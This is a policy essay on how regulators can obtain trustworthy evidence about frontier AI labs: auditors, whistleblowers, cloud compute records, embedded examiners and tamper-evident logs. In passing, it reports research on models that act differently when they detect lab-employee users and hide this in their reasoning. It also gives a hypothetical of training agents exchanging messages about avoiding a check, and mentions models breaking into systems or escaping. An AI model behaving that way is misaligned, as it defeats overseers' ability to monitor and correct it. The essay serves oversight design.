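For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, limit their direct contact with the company and restrict who can see the findings. Some lawyers ask for no written report at all, so the engineers who need to fix the flaw may never get a clear account of it. Interviews can't show how common these practices are or how many later attacks they made possible, and investigators who sell reports have a reason to criticize lawyers who don't want them. But lawyers would have just as strong a motive to protect privilege at an AI lab whose model had broken into someone else's computers.

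Privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a lab would still have to produce its logs. It also doesn't cover legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC relied on that exception to reject Meta's claim of privilege over messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that anyone had destroyed research.

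Destroying or faking evidence is much riskier legally than leaving it unwritten. Anyone who does so to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started yet, faces up to 20 years in prison. Concealment can be a crime too. In November 2016 Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, testified to the FTC about an old data breach. Ten days later he learned that hackers had stolen data on about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The FTC learned of the new breach only a year later, after a new chief executive had investigated it. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

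These punishments apply to people who tamper with records or hide what they know from investigators. They don't generally require anyone to create records, and a court can't recover a conversation that nobody recorded. Google, for example, let employees' chats delete automatically after a day and trained staff to copy lawyers into sensitive messages. In a 2023 trial over its app store, the judge told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt the company. In another case, about its search engine, the judge criticised Google's efforts "to avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants" but imposed no penalty.

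Schwarcz and co-authors propose keeping investigators' work after a cyberattack confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, while requiring the company to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. A similar rule could work for AI labs. Engineers could write a frank account of why a model escaped without making it available to everyone who might sue, and officials would get the logs. The law would also need to require that written account, as drug rules require a factory to investigate a failed batch. Otherwise, a lawyer could advise the lab not to write one.

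## What can outside auditors and employees add?

An outside auditor or an employee may give a frank account of a failure even if the lab's lawyers discourage one. An auditor can spend weeks inside a company that a small agency could visit for only a day or two. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who has a reason to be lenient in order to keep the contract.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

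*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way around this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a state certificate, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

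A plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

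1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

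Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Their owners had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and these could include having their electricity cut off.

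The trial tested all four changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed, although Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The old system was also exceptionally bad. Before the study, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that its information was unreliable. Auditors of AI labs may start out more honest, in which case the same changes would help less.

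### What would work with five labs and a handful of auditors?

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy. New York already plans to charge large developers to fund its AI office, and a similar charge could cover fixed fees for auditors.

Random assignment matters less when there are only a few labs and a few qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while an AI regulator might have four or five to choose from. The regulator could still get the main benefit by choosing the auditor itself, so that labs couldn't pick a lenient one. It would also have to check whether the auditor sold other services to the lab or relied on it for early access to models.

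Repeat checks may work even better for AI than for pollution. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a lab can save the exact version of the model that the auditor tested. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests without telling the auditor which ones. An auditor who faked one result would have an 80% chance of escaping the check, and one who faked ten would have about an 11% chance. The second team should not compete for the same audits, which is why Gujarat used colleges that never audited these plants. A government testing institute could do the reruns.

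Accuracy bonuses would be harder to copy in AI audits. If one team gets a model to solve 62% of a set of virus problems and another gets 41%, the first team may simply have tried harder. Paying auditors to agree with each other could therefore discourage the extra effort that reveals a dangerous ability.

### How Facebook passed its privacy assessments

Facebook's privacy assessments had few of Gujarat's safeguards. In 2011, the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it. The settlement required Facebook to get an independent privacy assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, although the FTC had to approve the choice.

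PwC examined whether the privacy controls that Facebook had described were in place and working. In its report on the two years to February 2017, it concluded that they were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of users' privacy. But during that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. The redacted report that became public in 2018 didn't mention the transfer, and it is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about it.

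Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that assessments under FTC orders were much weaker than the word "audit" suggests, because assessors could rely heavily on what management told them. An accountant could truthfully confirm that Facebook required app developers to accept its rules without finding out whether the developers obeyed them. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had enforced those rules unevenly, partly based on how much money a developer brought in.

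The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook fixed some of these problems. Assessors must now gather facts and run tests themselves rather than rely mainly on management's word. Facebook may not mislead the assessors, and the FTC can remove them, but Facebook still pays them.

### When the regulator orders the report

British financial regulators can order a "skilled person" review under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The regulator decides what the review must cover. It can require the firm to hire an expert the regulator approves, or it can appoint the expert itself. The firm pays either way, and its accountants and other service providers have to help the expert.

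The Financial Conduct Authority used this power in 2014 to examine how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory, the consultancy that carried out the review, reported in 2016 that the bank had treated many of them inappropriately. But the review took more than two years, and the public didn't see the full report until a parliamentary committee published it in 2018.

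By contrast, New York's Department of Financial Services concluded in 2015 that Promontory's American business had toned down reports on a client, Standard Chartered, at the bank's request. The reports covered the bank's dealings with sanctioned countries. Promontory paid $15 million and agreed to stay out of some work for six months. A year earlier, PwC had paid the department $25 million for watering down a report on a Japanese bank. These cases fit the Gujarat results, though they don't prove that consultants are honest only when a regulator appoints them. New York's AI office is now part of the same department, which has some experience with auditors who soften their findings.

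A skilled-person review would suit an AI regulator that knew which question to ask but lacked the staff to answer it. For instance, the regulator could order a report on why a lab kept training a model after employees noticed strange behaviour, and make sure the lab didn't choose the author. The review would be less useful for finding a problem that nobody suspected.

### Six auditors by New Year's Eve

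Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. The White House announced the deadline on December 3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline applies to a promise from the September accord.

Under the commitment, each company chooses its own auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the auditor must assess whether the company's safety controls are working. An independent committee of the board receives the findings and is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. The published terms don't require the company to show the report to the government or the public.

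| | Gujarat trial | Facebook before 2019 | Skilled-person review | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Researchers, at random | Facebook, with FTC approval | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | Facebook | The firm | Unspecified, but presumably the company |
| What does the auditor check? | Pollution | Facebook's privacy controls | Whatever the regulator specifies | The company's safety controls |
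| Who gets the report? | The regulator and the plant | The FTC | The regulator | A board committee |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | A second team, without notice | The FTC, mostly on paper | The regulator | Unspecified |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no fixed date for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, so some auditors may start work before they know what they are auditing against. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by the same date.

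As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to a scope that leaves out the biggest risks, or review controls it helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but she is right about these omissions.

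An auditor's access could matter even more than its independence. The published terms don't entitle an auditor to read test transcripts, talk to engineers or use the model without its safeguards. An auditor with only a slide presentation and a list of policies would be in roughly the position PwC was in at Facebook.

These audits could still help regulators. An unfavourable report to a board committee creates a dated record that the directors knew about a problem. The FTC or the EU's AI Office could then demand that specific report, unless the lab had hired the auditor through its lawyers and successfully claimed privilege. A lab that boasted to customers about a narrow audit might also face a deception case.

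### Standards for a job that keeps changing

Auditors don't yet have an agreed standard for this work. Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026 to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors would continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company were trying to deceive them. If the accord required companies to state the level of an audit, a board could at least distinguish a brief check from a thorough one.

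Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of auditors' work. She also mentions a new service that combines quarterly technical tests of AI agents by auditors with SOC 2, an accountants' examination of a company's controls. Qualifications would keep out people who don't understand the models. But Gujarat required qualifications too, and many of its auditors still filed false reports because the plants chose and paid them.

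In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams. They would have a right to publish what they found, though Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material. It could not remove a finding merely because it made the company look bad.

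In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko put this plan to several critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called it "extremely naive". He argued that auditors need access to people above all, and that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none. He also feared that auditors who had a desk at the company and were invited to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expected the company to redact material for political and commercial reasons.

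A deeper objection is that auditors' methods lag behind the models. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who they identified as the user. The effect was small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to AI lab employees. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the change in behaviour harder for an auditor to notice. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

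Chiodo suggests sampling the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt replies that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every kind of job on the development team, which makes staffing another limit.

These objections are much weaker against an auditor who checks what the company did than against one who certifies that a model is safe. Even without a perfect virus test, an auditor can discover that the invented lab ran its test five times and reported only the lowest score, or released the model before anyone had answered a written objection. Engineers can often point an auditor to that kind of evidence if the auditor is allowed to speak to them alone.

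### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Employees sometimes go to the authorities themselves. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the companies' auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets (7%). Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%.

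The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet. Many had good reason to keep quiet, since 82% of the whistleblowers whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities.

Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no evidence that these rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

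### Protection in California, Europe and Washington

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true and must make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company also may not use a contract to stop these reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). This matters because OpenAI once made departing staff sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms in 2024 after journalists revealed them.

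SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester who saw the 62% virus score would probably qualify, but a salesperson who heard about it would not. California's general whistleblower law may cover other employees, because it protects anyone who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of law by their employer. However, it may not help an employee who reports a dangerous but legal practice. Neither law clearly protects an employee who goes to a newspaper.

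Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on the investigation. But anonymity gives little protection if only three people saw the score. The monthly updates may be more useful because they leave a record of how the company responded to the warning.

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can write anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can reply through the system with questions, such as which folder holds a transcript. Since August 2, 2026, EU rules against retaliation have also covered reports of AI Act violations. They protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, a much broader group than SB 53 covers. Someone in San Francisco can use the channel, but probably couldn't rely on the EU rules if an American employer fired them.

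Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report dangers, even if no specific law has been broken. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### Should regulators pay for tips?

At best, protection from retaliation leaves an employee no worse off for reporting a problem. Even that is hard to achieve, because a lawsuit can take years and other labs may quietly avoid hiring someone who reported an employer. An engineer with $3 million in shares whose value depends on a successful launch also has a strong reason to stay silent, even if no one threatens them.

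The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Copying this scheme for SB 53 would achieve almost nothing, because the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. A single violation therefore wouldn't qualify, and even 30% of the penalty would be only $300,000. By contrast, if the EU offered 10% of a €600 million fine, the reward would be €60 million. Neither law currently offers a reward, but someone who can show that a lab misled its investors about safety may be able to claim one from the SEC.

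Large rewards might lead an employee to let a small violation grow into an expensive one before reporting it, or to skip the internal channel that could have fixed it in a week. The SEC reduces the second problem by letting people report internally first and treating their tip as if it arrived on that date, provided they come to the agency within 120 days. Rewards also attract a lot of useless tips. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

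Some honest reports will be wrong. Suppose an engineer at the invented lab sees the 62% result, hears that the filing gives 41% and writes to the attorney general. The engineer doesn't know that testers found a grading error and that 41% is correct. The law should still protect the engineer, because a rule that protected only accurate reports would scare off employees who have seen only part of the evidence. An official could settle the matter by reading the transcripts and the note about the error.

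Other reports come from people who want money, revenge or a better job at a competitor. A bad motive doesn't make a report false, and officials can largely ignore the motive when the tip leads to records they can check. Thakur got a large reward for exposing the drug maker Ranbaxy, but he had also told inspectors where to look. Motive matters much more when the tip is only an opinion, such as that managers don't take safety seriously. Officials should hesitate to delay a launch based only on such a tip.

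### What employees revealed in 2026

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter. Sharma warned that the world was in peril and wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions. The letter got a lot of attention, but regulators had almost nothing to investigate because it did not accuse the company of breaking a particular rule.

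A New York Times report of September 29 found that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Executives called for faster testing in company emails that reporters saw, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

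This fills some of the gaps critics found in OpenAI's voluntary August report. Unlike a resignation letter, emails have dates, senders and recipients, so investigators can ask each person what they did next.

Leaked emails, like a company's own report, can mislead because somebody chose what to include. That person may have left out a reply that dealt with a concern raised in the leaked emails. The FTC and California's attorney general could both demand the rest of the correspondence.

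## Which tools could show how a model is trained and used inside the lab?

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development. The institute has tested frontier models for the British government for three years, but it relies on developers to give it access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no statutory powers to access models and no controls on training and internal use.

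An official with such powers would have much the same questions about a training run as about a model that only employees can use, but the answers are in different records.

| Question | Records of a training run | Records of internal use |
|---|---|---|
| How big is it? | Chip-scheduling logs, cloud bills | Number of staff accounts and running copies |
| What is it for? | The proposal for the run, the settings that decide what it rewards | Task descriptions, requests for access |
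| What safety steps did staff take? | Settings of the closed test environment, safety documents from before the run | The review before staff got access, monitoring settings |
| What warning signs appeared? | Monitoring alerts, transcripts of odd behaviour | Alerts, employees' complaints |
| Who allowed it to continue? | The log of pauses and restarts, messages from the same hours | Sign-offs, renewals of access |
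| What could the model reach? | Network rules, passwords stored in the test environment | Tool permissions, logs of the systems it opened |

Labs rarely publish much about how they train and use a model internally, and testing the model can't reveal this. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several developers, told CNBC that such tests can show whether a model is able to do something dangerous. He said that to judge the whole system, a tester may also need its instructions, tools, permissions and safety controls, and the logs of what it tried to do (凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNBC report).

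Knowing what a model is used for has become more important because labs use their models to build the next ones. In November, California's government proposed requiring transparency about this automated research (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The change history of a lab's training code could show how much of the code a model wrote and whether a person reviewed it.

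### Four ways to get the answers

The table applies the five tests for a disclosure tool to four ways of learning about training and internal use.

| | Periodic report | Request for records | Examiner with standing access | Data from a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evidence? | The lab | The official, but the lab does the search | The examiner | The official and the provider |
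| Did it exist before the request? | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can someone check it independently? | Only against other evidence | Against other records | Against live systems and staff | Against the lab's own figures |
| Does lying cost more than bad news? | Depends on the fine | More often, because faking records can be a crime | More often, for the same reason | The provider usually has less to hide |
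| Can the lab predict the check? | Yes | Once the request arrives | Only partly | Yes, but it can't easily change the data |

Periodic reports are a good way for officials to learn that a training run exists. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A lab could make such a report misleading by describing one large run as several small ones, or by reporting a plan and then changing it. An official could detect a split run by adding up the hours the lab's chips ran, and a changed plan by comparing it with the final settings.

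OpenAI has called for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and a regulator could ask for a copy to see what the lab thought the dangers were. But staff write such documentation to justify going ahead, so the regulator should also ask for the objections people raised to earlier drafts.

By requesting records, an official can see what staff wrote for each other. But the lab can read the request narrowly, or send ten million lines of logs with no guide to them, so the official should first ask for a list of the lab's record-keeping systems and what each one stores. Serial numbers also help the official spot missing records. If incident tickets are numbered 4,101 to 4,160 and the lab hands over 57 of them, the official can ask for the other three.

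An examiner with standing access can watch the monitoring screens during a run and sit in on the meeting where staff decide whether to continue it. Staff may respond by having the real discussion somewhere else. This has happened at banks. In September 2022, American regulators fined Wall Street firms a total of $1.8 billion because employees had discussed business on personal phones and apps without keeping the messages. An AI regulator would need a similar rule requiring labs to keep messages about their work. Examiners should also have the same read-only accounts as the lab's safety team and be able to choose whom to interview.

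### What a cloud bill can prove

Many labs rent at least some of their chips from cloud providers, which know how many chips each lab used and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these providers could keep records for regulators and help verify what developers report.

Suppose the invented lab rents 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and in practice manages about 40% of that. The total is:

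100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

If the lab reports a training run of 0.8 × 10^26 operations, just under California's threshold, it has explained only about a quarter of the computing power it paid for. There may be a good explanation for the rest, such as failed experiments or answering customers' questions, but the official can now ask about it, and the lab would need records to support its answer.

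The same data could help check a promised pause. OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. A provider's records should show the change, though less clearly if the company used the chips for other work.

A cloud computing bill reveals almost nothing about what a model learned or what staff noticed. It is also a poor source of information about a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres. An official could check electricity meters and chip purchases instead, but these give only a rough upper limit on the size of a training run. Some cloud providers also aren't very independent of the labs. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

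American officials have tried to use cloud data before. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American labs.

### Did anyone see the warning?

In a hypothetical example, a lab is training agents to find flaws in software. On day 12 of a 40-day run, monitoring software flags that the agents are leaving each other messages in a shared folder, including one about avoiding a check. An engineer opens a ticket. The next morning, the team leader marks it low priority and the run continues. Months later, a regulator asks whether staff saw a warning sign during training and went ahead.

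The company's lawyers reply in writing, "Staff monitored the run throughout, reviewed every high-priority alert and found no grounds for a pause." The reply is true because the team leader had lowered the priority of the alert, so it no longer counted as high-priority. The answer is still useful because it commits the company to a claim that officials can compare with the records. If officials had only this answer, they would probably end the inquiry.

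**The logs** show the alert at 4:42 p.m., the ticket eight minutes later, the change of priority at 9:10 the next morning and no pause. That is enough to answer the regulator's question, but the official has to find the alert first. If the run produced 4,000 alerts and the official reads 50 at random, the chance of picking this one is about 1%. Random checks work well for finding common faults but are likely to miss a single important event. The official would do better to ask for every alert that led to a ticket and every alert whose priority somebody changed.

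In interviews, the engineer says the agents seemed to be hiding something and the team leader heard this on a call. The team leader remembers a call about a formatting bug, and mentions that a pause would have delayed the work by a week. No log contains any of this. But memories can be wrong, and both employees may worry about their jobs, especially if a company lawyer is in the room. The team leader may also have been right. The transcripts might show that the "messages" were harmless leftovers from an earlier task.

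The order of these steps affects what the regulator learns. An official who starts with the written question tells everyone at the lab which event is important. It would be safer to first require the lab to preserve its records, then read the logs, interview the engineer and the team leader separately, and ask for the company's explanation last.

Few AI regulators could do all of this. The EU's AI Office could get the logs but perhaps not the interviews, and the FTC would usually need to suspect wrongdoing first.

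### Wills's case for supervision

Wills wants a regulator with broad powers to gather information routinely and the discretion to decide how to act on it. A law would ban developers from training models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information about anything that worried them, read internal documents and observe meetings.

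At first, supervisors might do little more than pass on good safety practices from one lab to another. If they later found serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills argues that this suits a technology whose worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors would also hear about new abilities, and about how labs use their own models, before the public did.

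The ban on unsupervised training would require developers to notify officials before training began, so officials would no longer have to prove that a law covers a lab before requesting the evidence that it does. Officials would still need to detect any company that trained a large model without telling them, and cloud data could also help with that.

Wills recommends supervision only under three conditions, which he sets out in his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. He believes frontier AI meets all three. For information about training, the first condition looks fairly easy to meet, because reports and occasional requests leave too much under the lab's control. The third is less certain, because Silicon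 Valley Bank's examiners had the information and discretion Wills wants for AI supervisors and were still too slow.

### Officials inside the building

Several American proposals from 2026 would put outsiders inside AI labs. They differ over who the outsiders would be and what they could do.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper that appeared on the Washington Sun's website in November, proposes a dedicated team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. It cites the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants as precedents. The examiners would review safeguards while staff were still building a model. National laboratories and government agencies would first define hazard levels, each with required safeguards, similar to the safety levels for biological laboratories. This would give examiners a standard to check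 against, which AI regulators now lack. The paper proposes six months for writing the standard, which seems very short.

The framework offers examiners "full access to facilities and models" but doesn't mention internal messages or interviews with staff. In the example above, an examiner with only that access could test the agents without learning about the 9:10 decision.

The SAFE AI Act draft that Hashim and colleagues described would also embed government evaluators, but the sponsors' later announcement is less specific. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes", which could mean either officials or private auditors. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text in November, so this part could change.

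California may use private auditors. Its governor proposes independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state recently passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a public register of AI auditors. A new bill, the Assure Act, would extend the state's rules to model development and to more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

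Inspectors based permanently at a site can still miss a serious problem if they don't understand the signs of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid before workers found the hole in 2002, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick. GAO concluded in 2004 that the commission should have spotted the corrosion. The commission's inspectors had seen some of the signs, including rust in an air filter, but hadn't understood how serious they were. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had given the commission false information, and paid $28 million.

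### Who would do the job, and could anyone trust them?

An AI examiner would have to recognise the equivalent of that rust, and people who can do so earn a great deal at the labs. Wills replies that a government can offer public service and real decision-making power instead of matching the labs' salaries. That will attract some people, and the AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a capable team. But the FDA's trouble keeping drug inspectors suggests a sense of purpose may not be enough to make them stay.

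Few people would be needed. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American banking groups. The same staffing for five AI labs would take 75 to 100 people. If each cost $500,000 a year, 100 people would cost $50 million a year, which the labs could pay through fees. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) suggests that with only about five labs to assess, the government could do the work faster and more independently than private organisations. The FRONTIER Act would instead have a new Commerce Department official license private verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

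Well-paid examiners could still be too lenient. A regulator can rotate them between labs and make them wait before joining a company they supervised. It can also have one team ask every lab the same question, such as how staff handle alerts during training. That team would notice when other labs do things better, which an examiner used to one lab's habits may miss.

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, worries more about examiners with too little power. According to 凤凰网, she pointed out that the embedded evaluators in Anthropic's plan could only investigate and report, whereas bank supervisors can give binding orders. Hill said that if a company chose the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, they would look much like an internal compliance department. Ziegler agrees that evaluators have no veto, but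 says they can force a company to make an informed decision. That is somewhat useful to a regulator, because the company can no longer say it didn't know.

Examiners with a veto might abuse it, for example by delaying a lab because its chief executive had criticised the president, or by insisting on a pet theory of safety. Wills acknowledges that supervision can be arbitrary, and would limit it to the most capable systems and most serious risks. The November framework would confine examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. The limit on business decisions is hard to apply, because continuing a training run to meet a launch date is a business decision that an examiner should ask about. Requiring examiners to give written reasons and letting labs appeal quickly to a judge would probably protect labs better than that limit.

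Hill also notes that constant supervision is expensive and may favour big companies over smaller rivals. A high threshold for computing power would exempt most start-ups, but not a small company trying to join the leaders.

Every examiner is also another person a spy could bribe or hack. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. But keeping officials out would not make a lab's secrets safe, because labs can also expose them by mistake, as Anthropic had done with some of its source code shortly before.

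Examiners can reduce the risk by working on the lab's premises and taking away notes and digital fingerprints of the files instead of a copy of the model. But if they read the files on the lab's computers, the lab can see which ones interest them. The regulator could keep both the files and the examiners' searches private by running a separate reading room inside the lab's building, with a full copy of the logs.

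### Checking a run without reading the secrets

Technology might let officials verify some facts about a lab while seeing less of its information. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that AI development can be constrained in ways outsiders can verify and audit. So far, researchers have shown that such verification works for some simple facts and for small models.

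The most mature tool is a tamper-evident log. Software calculates a digital fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint. Each night, the lab sends the regulator the latest fingerprint, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the log's contents. If someone deletes the day-12 alert in June, the later fingerprints no longer match the ones the regulator holds. Web browsers have relied on a similar method for years to catch fake security certificates. If each employee also signs entries with a personal digital key, the log shows whose key approved a change. None of this stops someone from writing a false entry or turning off the monitoring software.

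Researchers can also check a training run by repeating part of it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer hands over its data, code and saved versions of the model. The checker retrains the model from one saved version to the next and sees whether the results nearly match. Because a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, testing it on the listed data also helps show whether the developer really used that data. The method caught every known way of forging such records, including tricks that had defeated an earlier scheme. But the main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a frontier model is thousands of times larger. The checker also needs access to the data, code and saved models, which are the lab's most valuable secrets.

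A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing what went into it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents one for training. For a tiny model with 10 million parameters, each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove.

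Chips could also keep records. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips regularly save fingerprints of the model they are training, so that inspectors could sample the chips and compare them with the lab's account. That remains a proposal, but Nvidia already sells chips that can sign a statement about the software they are running. Anyone who obtains the signing key could forge such a statement. In October 2025, university researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract such keys from Intel and AMD server processors, and showed that the attack could undermine Nvidia's statements too. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a lab would have if it owned the machine.

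A regulator could combine the tools that already work by requiring the lab to match every hour of chip time on its cloud bill to a run in the tamper-evident log. A lab that left out a whole run would then have chip time it couldn't explain, and one that altered a run's history would have fingerprints that didn't match.

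## Which tools could show whether safety evaluations are sound?

A tamper-evident log can prove that the invented lab ran its virus test and scored 38%, but not that the test was fair. Testers make several choices that affect the score, and an official can't interpret it without knowing what they chose.

### One model, five scores

Suppose the lab's five runs all used the same 200 problems and the version of the model the lab planned to release. The lab's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 50%.

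| Run | Help for the model | Attempts per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 | 38% |
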